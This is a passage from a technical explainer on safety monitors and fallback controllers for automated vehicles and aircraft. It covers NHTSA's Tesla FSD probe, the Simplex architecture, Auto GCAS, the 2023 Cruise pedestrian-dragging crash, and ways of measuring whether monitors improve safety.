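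In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The agency found more such crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A gap monitor that relied on the same perception software would therefore have raised no alert.

### Where the time goes

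A late warning can have several causes. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, NHTSA asks Tesla to split the delay into intervals for each condition in which FSD hands control back to the driver. The letter contains no measurements, so the durations in this table are invented. The distances are for a car travelling at 90 km/h, or 25 m/s.

| Interval | Duration | Distance travelled |
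|---|---|---|
| The obstruction comes into view → the system recognises it | 2 s | 50 m |
| The system recognises it → the driver gets an alert | 1 s | 25 m |
| The driver gets an alert → FSD disengages | 1 s | 25 m |

If the driver needs three seconds after the alert to take control, as Sharifi and colleagues assumed for a slower car, the car would travel another 50 m between FSD disengaging and the driver taking control. In total, it would travel 150 m in the six seconds from the first obstruction to human control. NHTSA also asks how long the system takes to decide whether to stay engaged, and whether it brakes, slows down or steers as it hands over.

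A more sensitive detector would shorten the first interval, and an earlier alert would shorten the second. A longer overlap between the alert and disengagement would leave less time in which nobody has proper control, although a system that can't see the road may not drive safely during the overlap either. Drivers' responses also depend on the form of the alert. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA wants to see any studies of how this affected drivers' ability to respond.

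Under the same letter, Tesla must describe the changes it has made since April 2023 to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking they cause, and report any resulting rise in missed detections. It must also provide counts of correct and incorrect detections for two versions of its monitor, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". Without both counts, a drop in false detections could look like an improvement even if the monitor had only become less sensitive.

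The driver's expectations affect the last part of the delay. NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla says that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". If drivers believe this, they have less reason to be ready to take over in fog.

### An update and an uncertain count

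Tesla began developing an update to its degradation detection on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported a fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA. According to NHTSA, Tesla's own analysis indicated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. It might still not have prevented those three, since an earlier alert helps only if the driver responds in time. The analysis gives no reason to expect a different outcome in the other six, so NHTSA's concern covers the updated system as well as the original. In March 2026, the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had it.

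The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing all crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. If the missing crashes differ from the known ones, the proportion of three in nine is also unreliable. A vehicle that didn't recognise the fog has no record of it, so somebody has to find the missed cases afterwards, as with missed pedestrians.

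The broad definition in the July letter is meant to reduce this problem. It counts a crash if FSD was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds before the crash began, even if the system disengaged at the last moment. It also counts crashes where only a later review or a consumer's complaint points to poor visibility. It excludes conditions the car can clear by itself, such as ordinary rain with the wipers on.

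Even a complete count would not give a crash rate for fog or glare, because NHTSA asks for Tesla's mileage by month, model and driving mode, but not by visibility. The nine crashes show that the monitor can fail in these conditions, but not how often it fails or whether people driving without assistance would have crashed less often on the same roads.

### Tesla's position and the state of the case

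Tesla says drivers using FSD must stay attentive and intervene when needed, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026), which draws on a Reuters story. Tesla did not immediately respond to Bloomberg News's request for comment on the upgraded investigation, Transport Topics reported. In an April 2025 earnings call, the company claimed that it had developed "direct photon-counting" and that this eliminates glare-related degradation in its camera system. NHTSA has asked for the test results and for the hardware and software versions in which the feature is active.

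Musk has also defended the removal of radar. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes messages in which Musk accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no such radar existed at the time. He said ordinary radar added more noise than information and would make the car less safe. Electrek, whose editor took part in the exchange, replies that high-resolution radar has been available for years.

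Musk's argument is somewhat convincing for the controller, which has to decide what to do when a noisy radar contradicts a good camera, but less so for a monitor. A monitor could use radar solely to warn that the cameras may have missed a vehicle ahead, since sunlight does not blind radar and fog affects it much less than it affects cameras. Such a monitor would raise some false alarms, because car radars also pick up echoes from bridges and road signs.

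An internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us" may contain evidence on this question. Tesla gave it to NHTSA during the preliminary evaluation, and the agency considers it relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. Electrek infers that the document shows radar catching hazards that cameras miss, but its contents are not public and the title alone is not enough to confirm this.

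On 6 August 2026, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of the 24 answers from 12 August to 23 September. These include the answers on the radar document, the individual crashes and the trade-off with false alarms. The deadline for the answer on the intervals between obstruction, recognition, alert and disengagement did not change. At that point the engineering analysis was still open, and the agency had neither found a defect nor sought a recall.

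The public may never see the measured delays. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asked NHTSA to permanently withhold the preliminary evaluation answers it marked confidential, arguing that they would help competitors and that hostile parties could use them to damage the brand. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for the whole of a later response, so no public version of that response exists.

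## Switching to a safe fallback

When Tesla's driver-assistance system loses its view of the road, the human driver is the fallback. A driverless vehicle needs a software fallback, and engineers must decide in advance what it does and when it takes over. Many designs build on the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system is as safe as one and has the features of the other.

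### The Simplex architecture

A Simplex system has an advanced controller that performs well but that nobody can prove is safe. It also has a simple controller that engineers have verified, though it performs less well. A decision rule switches to the simple controller before the system reaches a state from which that controller could no longer recover.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with two programs that sort a list, one slow and verified, the other fast and unverified. A small checker lets the fast program rearrange the items but not change them, then tests whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct even if the fast program is faulty.

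Commands to a physical machine, such as steering commands, can rarely be checked for correctness. Sha's solution is to judge the state that a command would lead to. Any command that might take the machine outside the region where it remains stable is rejected, and all others are allowed.

Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight-control software is complex and was new with the aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The aircraft should stay within limits the secondary controller can handle while the normal one is flying it.

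The guarantee holds only if faults in the advanced controller cannot corrupt the simple controller or the switching software, and if the simple controller runs on time and works correctly despite all the faults the engineers have assumed.

### When the switch has to come

A state is recoverable if the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, the simple controller takes over whenever a check using reachability analysis shows that the advanced controller might put the system in an unrecoverable state before the next check.

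Suppose a vehicle travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and its simple controller can only brake, at 5 m/s². The table shows how much road the vehicle needs to stop, given a total delay of 0.4 seconds. The breakdown of that delay is invented.

| Stage | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next check | 0.1 s | 1.5 m |
| Compute the verdict and send the command | 0.1 s | 1.5 m |
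| Brakes build up pressure | 0.2 s | 3 m |
| Braking from 15 m/s to a stop | 3 s | 15² / (2 × 5) = 22.5 m |
| Total | 3.4 s | 28.5 m |

The switch must therefore come while the obstacle is at least 28.5 m away, assuming the vehicle holds its speed during the 0.4-second delay. If a faulty controller accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time, the vehicle reaches 15.8 m/s and needs 31.1 m, so a careful designer would use the larger figure.

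The assumed braking strength matters more. On a wet road where the vehicle can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 43.5 m to stop. If it still switches to the simple controller 28.5 m from the obstacle, it hits the obstacle at about 9.5 m/s (34 km/h), even though the monitor and the simple controller have both worked as designed.

If fog prevents the sensors from detecting an obstacle more than 25 m away, a vehicle travelling at 15 m/s is in an unrecoverable state before it detects the obstacle. It has to slow to 13.9 m/s in advance, so the rule must limit speed even when the sensors detect no obstacle.

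A more capable fallback can take over later. With brakes that achieve 8 m/s², the vehicle could delay the switch until the obstacle was 20.1 m away, so the advanced controller would run more of the time. But harder braking is more dangerous for standing passengers and for the car behind. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) also aims for more capable fallbacks, by designing backup controllers that stay safe over the largest possible set of states and recover in time.

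### Switching in aircraft

In aviation, this approach is called run-time assurance. The standards organisation ASTM International published a practice for it, F3269, for unmanned aircraft in 2017 and later extended it to other aircraft systems. The advanced controller, called the complex function in the standard, runs alongside a safety monitor, one or more recovery functions and a switch. Developers can then focus their safety evidence on the monitor, recovery functions and switch, which are simple enough to verify.

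The best-known system of this type protects human pilots. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) prevents fighter aircraft from hitting the ground while under control, for instance when high acceleration makes the pilot lose consciousness. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to this type of crash. Here the pilot replaces the advanced controller. This fits Sha's account, in which one example of an unverifiable component is a hospital patient operating a painkiller pump.

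The system uses the aircraft's position and a terrain map to predict whether a recovery manoeuvre would still clear the ground. According to Aerospace Testing International, it prompts the pilot first, takes control if the pilot doesn't respond, and hands control back once the aircraft is on a safe path. The manoeuvre is always similar, with the aircraft rolling upright and pulling up hard. Defence Blog reports that the pilot can override it.

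Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and a system that pulled up during a deliberate low pass would disrupt the mission and might lead pilots to turn it off. The designers therefore ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and avoiding collisions third. The system waits to pull up until almost the last moment, when a pilot aware of the danger would already have done so. Waiting this long leaves less room for errors in the map or the predicted path.

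The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. In *Auto GCAS*, the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions. The counts of saves can't confirm this figure because they leave out the crashes the system failed to prevent.

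In development tests that ended in 2010, the system performed 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure, according to the U.S. Air Force. If the pull-ups were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 560. The tests are good evidence that the manoeuvre works once triggered, but weaker evidence that it triggers at the right time in service.

Fighter aircraft have two advantages over road vehicles. Engineers can map the ground in advance because it doesn't move, and climbing is almost always a safe way to avoid hitting it, while no single manoeuvre is as reliable on a street.

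### Correcting commands instead of replacing the controller

A switch takes all control away from the advanced controller. A safety filter leaves it in charge but changes each command as little as possible, and only when the command would be unsafe. For the vehicle above, the filter can use a safety margin h, the gap d minus the distance the vehicle needs to stop at speed v:

h = d − (0.4v + v²/10)

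A common method, the control barrier function, limits how fast this margin may shrink. The filter picks the acceleration a closest to the one requested that satisfies:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The designer chooses α. A smaller value makes the filter intervene earlier and more gently. For a stationary obstacle, the condition becomes a ≤ (αh − v) / (0.4 + 0.2v). The table compares a switch with this filter at α = 1 per second, assuming that the vehicle is still travelling at 15 m/s at each distance and carries out the filter's commands immediately.

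| Gap | Highest acceleration the filter allows | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 1.9 m/s² | no action |
| 43.5 m | 0 | no action |
| 38.5 m | −1.5 m/s² | no action |
| 33.5 m | −2.9 m/s² | no action |
| 28.5 m | −4.4 m/s² | full braking, −5 m/s² |

The filter intervenes about 15 m earlier and brakes progressively, which is easier on passengers and following traffic. It also intervenes more often, including on approaches where the advanced controller would have braked in time. A switch is usually easier to verify, because only the simple controller matters once it triggers. A filter's many small corrections can also mask a deteriorating controller unless the operator logs them.

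Runtime enforcement also edits commands, in this case discrete ones such as "accelerate" or "brake". The enforcer in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (June 2026) can suppress a command, delay it or insert one of its own. When it holds a command back, the previous one stays in effect, so the machine always has an instruction.

Its main example is a car with a faulty cruise controller that must stay more than 10 m behind another car travelling at a constant 50 km/h. The car starts 95 m behind at 36 km/h, and the controller keeps accelerating. These are the enforcer's interventions:

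| Time | Controller's command | Gap | Enforcer's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | accelerate | 98.9 m | holds the command back |
| 1.29 s | none | 100 m | releases it |
| 5.22 s | none | 100 m | inserts "hold speed" |
| 9.0 s | accelerate | 79.2 m | suppresses the command |
| 10.67 s | none | 70 m | inserts "slow down" |

After 15 seconds, the gap is 55.6 m and the car is closing at only about 1 m/s. Without the enforcer, the gap would eventually fall below 10 m.

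The method's transparency rule requires the enforcer to pass on any command that keeps the system within its specification. The enforcer therefore intervenes only when the specification requires it, but the specification may be stricter than necessary. At 1.0 seconds, for example, the car was slower than the one ahead and almost 100 m behind it, so accelerating posed no immediate danger. The enforcer still blocked the command because the engineers had allowed acceleration only at gaps above 100 m.

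An enforcer must also have, in each permitted state, at least one command that leads to another permitted state. This is much the same requirement as recoverability in Simplex. The enforcer took an average of 4.67 milliseconds per command on an ordinary processor, with one command per second. But the method works only for models simple enough for software to compute which states are reachable, and the test was an easy one because the leading car never brakes.

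### What a monitor may take from a learned component

Simplex systems tend to be over-cautious because the verified part has so little information about its surroundings. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by letting the monitor use some outputs of the learned software it guards against, which safety standards normally prohibit.

They start from an earlier design, Perception Simplex, in which a conventional lidar program looks for obstacles that the neural network has missed. The program is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the program's settings. Engineers can use this to calculate a speed at which the vehicle can always stop in time. But the program has no information about lanes, so it may trigger an emergency stop for an obstacle beside the vehicle's path.

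In Synergistic Simplex, the monitor takes lane boundaries from the learned software. The vehicle brakes for obstacles in its own lane, eases off the throttle for those in adjacent lanes, and ignores the rest. The monitor may use an output only if that output and the function being monitored don't depend on each other. Lane detection meets this condition because it doesn't use the list of obstacles, and obstacle detection doesn't use the lanes.

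The monitor must not use the output of an earlier stage that feeds the obstacle detector, such as software that cleans up the sensor data. A fault in that stage could make the detector miss an obstacle and give the monitor wrong data at the same time.

Under this condition, the vehicle is still protected if only the obstacle detector fails. If lane detection fails too, the new design is riskier than the old one. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault leads directly to an unsafe action, f₂ the probability that an obstacle fault does so when the monitor doesn't stop it, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault misleads the monitor. The last column uses invented values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4.

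| Design | Risk when both functions fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 0.60 |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 0.20 |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 0.36 |

Bansal and colleagues accept this because neither design guarantees safety when lane detection fails. How often both functions fail together therefore matters, and the independence condition doesn't determine it. Two functions can meet that condition while sharing a camera or the early layers of a neural network, so glare could disable both.

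In simulation, the researchers made the learned software miss a parked obstacle. When the obstacle was in the vehicle's lane, the unprotected software crashed in all ten runs, while both monitored designs, Perception Simplex and Synergistic Simplex, stopped in time in all ten. When the obstacle was in the next lane, no design crashed, but Perception Simplex completed the route in only one of ten runs and Synergistic Simplex in seven. Ten runs is a small sample, but a difference this large between the two monitored designs would arise by chance only about one time in fifty.

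The monitor can also send the obstacle's location back to the planning software and request a new plan, braking only if that plan is unsafe too. In a separate simulation with an obstacle in the vehicle's lane, the vehicle completed 29 of 39 runs this way. All these results assume stationary obstacles, working sensors and correct lane detection, so they don't cover pedestrians who step into the road.

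### The Cruise collision of October 2023

Simplex guarantees safety only if the fallback is safe in the state where it takes over. On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco carried out a fallback manoeuvre while a pedestrian was trapped underneath it.

The most detailed account is a technical investigation that Cruise (2024) commissioned from Exponent, an engineering consultancy, and filed with a California regulator. A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hit the pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car.

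| Time from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 35 km/h |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane while the car is still 6.6 m from the point of impact |
| −0.25 s | The car starts to send braking and steering commands |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 30 km/h, then runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | It moves off again to pull over |
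| 5.8 s | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 6 m |

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her only by commanding the brakes at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which was when she landed in the lane. A system that waited until then to respond would have had to brake immediately. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable and that a human driver would probably have hit her too.

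Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, puts more weight on earlier warning signs. At 4.8 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian, its predictions were consistent with the Nissan colliding with her, but its software considered only conflicts with the car's own path. Exponent also lists the failure to anticipate that she might enter the lane as a contributing factor.

The second movement had different causes. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that after a collision, the software chose between staying in place and pulling over out of traffic, depending on who was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. The software detected the collision, and it treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person. But just before the impact, the lidars used for tracking detected only the pedestrian's raised leg. The software wrongly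 located her beside the car, classified the collision as a side impact and chose to pull over.

A map error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, where a pull-over should end, but the edge of that lane was mislabelled on the map, so the software did not classify the position as a stopping place. With a correct map, the car might have stayed where it was even though its software had misjudged the impact.

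The fallback thus relied on the same object tracking as normal driving, and on a detailed map. This did not meet Sha's first condition, that faults in the complex part must not corrupt the simple one. The car finally stopped because of a much simpler check, which did not have to recognise a person. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion, one rear wheel turned at a different rate from the others, and the accumulated difference put the car into a degraded state that required it to stop. Koopman notes that without this check, the car might have dragged her up to 30 m.

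Nobody had a chance to intervene between the two movements, because the car stood still for only about a twentieth of a second and the remote assistance staff connected when it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their approval before moving again. Exponent found that an alert human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

The recall covered 950 copies of the driving software. Cruise reported that with the update, the car would have remained stationary in this collision, but the recall report contains no proposal for a person to check before a car moves after other kinds of collision.

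### When stopping is the hazard

Requiring vehicles to always stop and stay put would have spared the pedestrian some of her injuries, but it creates other dangers. Cruise had to recall its software again because of unexpected braking, which may increase the risk of a rear-end collision when another road user is following closely, according to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*.

Stopping is more dangerous on fast roads. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Teslas that stopped in live freeway lanes in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles hit both from behind, and both Tesla drivers died. Tesla's reports to the regulator confirm that a driver-assistance system was engaged, but the company redacted its account of the crashes, so it is unclear whether a fallback stopped the cars.

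Both crashes happened in the dark, when drivers typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard, according to the research Exponent cites. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a following driver who then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 135 to 165 m to stop. A vehicle's fallback therefore has to account for the traffic behind it as well as its own stopping distance, and a stop in a live lane should count as recoverable only if that traffic can stop too.

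The safest response after a collision depends on the road. On the San Francisco street, where the speed limit was 25 mph (40 km/h), waiting for a remote operator to look through the cameras would have delayed traffic, but vehicles approaching the stopped car would have been moving fairly slowly. On a freeway at night, the same wait could be fatal. A company that can't give its cars a safe way to leave the lane there has good reason to exclude freeways from the operational design domain.

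## Measuring whether a monitor makes the system safer

A monitor that triggers a fallback at the right moment can prevent an accident, but every needless stop costs time and may create a new danger. The balance depends heavily on how rare hazards are. Suppose a hazard arises in one minute of driving out of 10,000. A monitor catches 99% of hazards and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the other minutes. A million minutes of driving then break down like this:

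| | Hazard | No hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 1,000 | 1,099 |
| No alarm | 1 | 998,900 | 998,901 |

About 9% of the alarms (99 of 1,099) are real. Overall accuracy is almost useless as a measure, because this monitor is right in 99.9% of minutes and a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.99%.

If the monitor caught all 100 hazards, the share of its alarms that are real would rise only to 9.1%, while cutting false alarms by 90% would raise it to 50%. If a better controller made hazards ten times rarer and the monitor stayed the same, the share would fall to 1%.

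Whether 9% is good enough depends on what an alarm triggers. This monitor raises a false alarm about once every 17 hours of driving. Passengers would hardly notice if the vehicle slowed for a few seconds, but an emergency stop endangers whoever is behind. NHTSA found that hard braking by driverless Zoox vehicles contributed to four collisions with vulnerable road users, three of which caused injuries. The recall notice (NHTSA, 2025) covers 258 vehicles and gives the example of a motorcyclist approaching rapidly from behind. NHTSA attributes the braking to the driving system as a whole rather than to a separate monitor, but a monitor that controls the brakes can cause the same problem.

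### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that cover both effects. They give each situation a safety score S and a mission score M, which add up what happens from that moment to the end of the run. They then compare the system with the monitor, without it, and with perfect perception:

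Safety gain = average of (S with monitor − S without monitor)

Residual hazard = average of (S with perfect perception − S with monitor)

Availability cost = average of (M without monitor − M with monitor)

Suppose the shuttle makes 10,000 trips, and 20 of them would end in a collision without a monitor but none would with perfect perception. The monitor prevents 14 of these collisions and needlessly ends 300 other trips. If a trip without a collision scores 1 for safety and a completed trip scores 1 for the mission, the safety gain is 14/10,000 = 0.0014, the residual hazard is 0.0006 and the availability cost is 0.03. The safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the hazard of the unmonitored system, here 0.0020.

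If five of the 300 needless stops also lead to rear-end collisions, the safety gain falls to 0.0009 and the residual hazard rises to 0.0011. Scoring safety and mission performance on separate scales lets a false alarm count against both. Guerin and colleagues give the example of a drone that has to make an emergency landing. Its mission no longer matters, but a monitor that rejects a good landing site can still cause harm, because there may not be another.

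Separate scales also avoid the arbitrary weight that determined the choice between software versions A and B. A monitor that kept the shuttle in its depot would achieve the maximum safety gain of 0.0020, but its availability cost would be 0.998.

The result also depends on what counts as a hazard. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that meets a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars. They disturbed the camera images with smoke, sun flare, noise and other faults in 53 runs of 220 frames each. The monitor stopped the car if the image contrast fell too low or if a detected object appeared implausibly suddenly. They scored the same monitor in two ways:

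| What counts as a hazard | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error by the pedestrian detector | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| A collision with the pedestrian | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

By the first standard, the monitor caught three quarters of the errors and rejected few good frames. By the second, it prevented only about four of the eight accidents and cut driving time by 80%. Many detector errors never lead to a collision, and a single false alarm ended the run. If each frame independently had a 6.5% chance of a false alarm, the first would typically come after about 15 of the 220 frames. A car that could drive on after a false alarm would lose much less time.

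Researchers have since used the three measures to compare other monitors for cars, as in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), and for aircraft. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) applied the measures to a neural network that locates the runway during landing. The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images. The paper combined three monitors. One checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the operational design domain, one checked for unfamiliar images, and one checked for unusual activity inside the network.

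| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Gain from random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.041 |
| Unfamiliar images | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.039 |
| Network activity | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.021 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.082 |

The last column follows from the paper's figures but does not appear in the paper. Together, the monitors rejected 40.8% of all images (0.097 + 0.311 = 0.408). Rejecting that many at random would catch 40.8% of the errors, for a safety gain of 0.408 × 0.202 = 0.082. The combination removed almost half of the hazard, but mainly by rejecting many images, and only the monitor of network activity clearly did better than random rejection. Dario and colleagues consider the resulting availability too low for safety-critical systems.

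The monitor for unfamiliar images rejected every image deliberately corrupted with medium defocus blur or Gaussian noise, which reduced the residual hazard to zero. With medium frosted blur, it rejected about 19% of images and missed most of the network's errors. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for corrupted images because such corruptions are relatively rare in practice.

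The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes running the same simulated scenarios with and without the monitor. This measures the monitor's effect on safety more directly than scores for single images, which don't show how many accidents it prevents.

### A better controller in a less safe car

Developers retrain controllers often and would like to reuse a monitor's test results each time. Suppose a controller creates one hazard per 10,000 km and the monitor's coverage is 99%, meaning that it prevents 99% of the accidents the controller would otherwise cause. The system then has one accident per million km. Observing 100 hazards takes a million km of driving, while observing 100 accidents takes 100 million km. An assessor could therefore drive much less by measuring a retrained controller's hazard rate and reusing the coverage figure, but this works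 only if coverage stays the same when the controller changes.

*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tested this assumption in a driving simulator. The controller was a single neural network, trained to drive by reinforcement learning and saved at five stages of training. The monitor stayed the same throughout. It used conventional software and a lidar, which the controller did not use, to track obstacles and estimate their relative speed. It triggered emergency braking when an obstacle came too close for the car's speed.

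Each version of the controller drove the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. Terrosi and colleagues ran each scenario without the monitor until the car crashed or reached its destination. They then replayed the recorded run with the monitor on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. They logged earlier alerts as false alarms and didn't let them affect the car. Otherwise, a needless stop could have delayed the car so that it never met the hazard, and they could not have tested whether the monitor could handle it.

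The table compares the second and fifth stages of training.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 0.76 → 0.57 | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 0.73 → 0.54 | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 0.75 → 0.60 | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.192 → 0.220 |
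| Average | 0.60 → 0.42 | 0.75 → 0.58 | 0.154 → 0.174 |

The controller on its own improved in every traffic condition, by 31% on average, but the crash rate of the car with the monitor rose by 13%. Assuming that coverage stayed at its stage 2 level would have led to a prediction of 0.107 crashes per km at stage 5, which is 39% below the actual rate.

The monitor still helped at every stage, and the monitored car was safer at stage 5 than at stages 1, 3 and 4. But a developer who tested the controllers alone would have chosen stage 5, although the monitored car was safest in tests at stage 2. The size of the increase in crashes is uncertain, since each run contains at most one crash and each figure therefore comes from no more than 600. The small rise in default traffic could easily be due to chance. The drop in coverage is much larger and appears in all four conditions.

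### How coverage falls

A monitor's coverage, the share of accidents it prevents, depends on which hazards the controller creates. In an invented example, a monitor prevents 90% of the accidents from hazards like a stopped car straight ahead, but 20% of those from hazards like a cyclist cutting in from the side.

| | Hazards before training | Accidents prevented | Hazards after training | Accidents prevented |
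|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for the monitor | 80 | 72 | 30 | 27 |
| Hard for the monitor | 20 | 4 | 28 | 5.6 |
| Total | 100 | 76 | 58 | 32.6 |

The controller now creates 42% fewer hazards over the same distance, but coverage has fallen from 76% to 56%, and accidents have risen from 24 to about 25.

Accidents rise here only because training added eight hard hazards. If it had removed the 50 easy ones and left the 20 hard ones unchanged, coverage would still have fallen, to 62%, but there would have been only 19 accidents. According to *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010), improving one component is certain to help the whole system only if the change corrects some failures and introduces no new ones. Retraining a neural network may introduce new failures.

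Their analysis also shows why average figures for the two parts are not enough. Let θ(x) be the probability that the controller creates a hazard in situation x, and C(x) the monitor's coverage in that situation. Then:

accident rate = average θ × (1 − average C) − covariance of θ and C

The covariance is negative if the monitor tends to be weak in the same situations as the controller. Suppose the shuttle spends 90% of its time on quiet streets and 10% at busy crossings:

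| | Share of time | Hazards per 10,000 minutes | Coverage | Accidents per 10,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet streets | 90% | 1 | 99% | 0.01 |
| Busy crossings | 10% | 11 | 59% | 4.51 |
| Average over time | | 2 | 95% | 0.46 |

Multiplying the averages gives 2 × 0.05 = 0.10 accidents per 10,000 minutes, but the true figure is 4.6 times higher. When the covariance is positive, multiplying overestimates the accident rate instead, so the product isn't a reliable upper or lower limit.

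The same problem affects tests that inject artificial faults, like the smoke and sun flare in the pedestrian simulation. These tests measure coverage for the injected faults, but Popov and Strigini point out that coverage for real faults could in principle be anywhere between 0 and 1. Popov and Strigini trust the method more when the artificial faults have the same distribution as the real ones, for instance when engineers expose a computer to a stronger dose of the same radiation it will encounter in use.

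### Limits of the experiment and related evidence

Terrosi and colleagues present their result as proof that the effect exists, without claiming it is common. Their car's controller was immature, and even at stage 5 the car crashed every 2.4 km on average without the monitor. A well-trained controller might behave differently. Finding out how often coverage falls would require repeated training runs.

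Under the replay method, the monitor also could not cause crashes. In default traffic at stage 5, it raised a false alert in 0.6% of the simulation's time steps. At ten steps per second, this averages one false alert every 17 seconds, although the alerts probably came in clusters. A car that braked hard at each one would be nearly undrivable and might well cause more crashes than the monitor prevented. The experiment therefore shows how coverage can change, but not whether this monitor would make a real car safer.

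No direct replication or rebuttal seems to have appeared by late 2026. A related study, Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, kept the learned controller and changed the vehicle. A simulated vehicle had to reach a goal among ten stationary obstacles, while a safety filter corrected any command that would leave too little room to brake. The filter calculated the braking distance as:

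mass × speed² / (2 × braking force)

Halving the braking force or doubling the mass doubles the distance the vehicle needs to stop. When Stolz and colleagues changed these values without updating the filter, collisions occurred, mainly with weak brakes or a heavy vehicle. Updating the filter eliminated collisions in every configuration they tested. With weak brakes, the updated filter also intervened more often, so more interventions do not necessarily mean the system is less safe.

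The two studies suggest that developers should retest the combination of controller, monitor and vehicle whenever any of them changes. Terrosi and colleagues acknowledge that this is much more work than assessing the controller and the monitor separately. Replaying a fixed set of scenarios in simulation reduces the work, but a retrained controller may create hazards that the old scenarios don't contain.

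### Failure causes shared by monitor and controller

A monitor is least useful if it fails for the same reason as the controller. Suppose each fails in one of every 1,000 dangerous situations. If their failures were independent, both would fail in one of every million. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain why separate development doesn't justify that figure. Some situations are difficult for any design, so when one component fails, the other is more likely to fail too. If the monitor fails in one in ten of the situations where the controller fails, both fail in one of every 10,000 dangerous situations, 100 times as often as the independent estimate.

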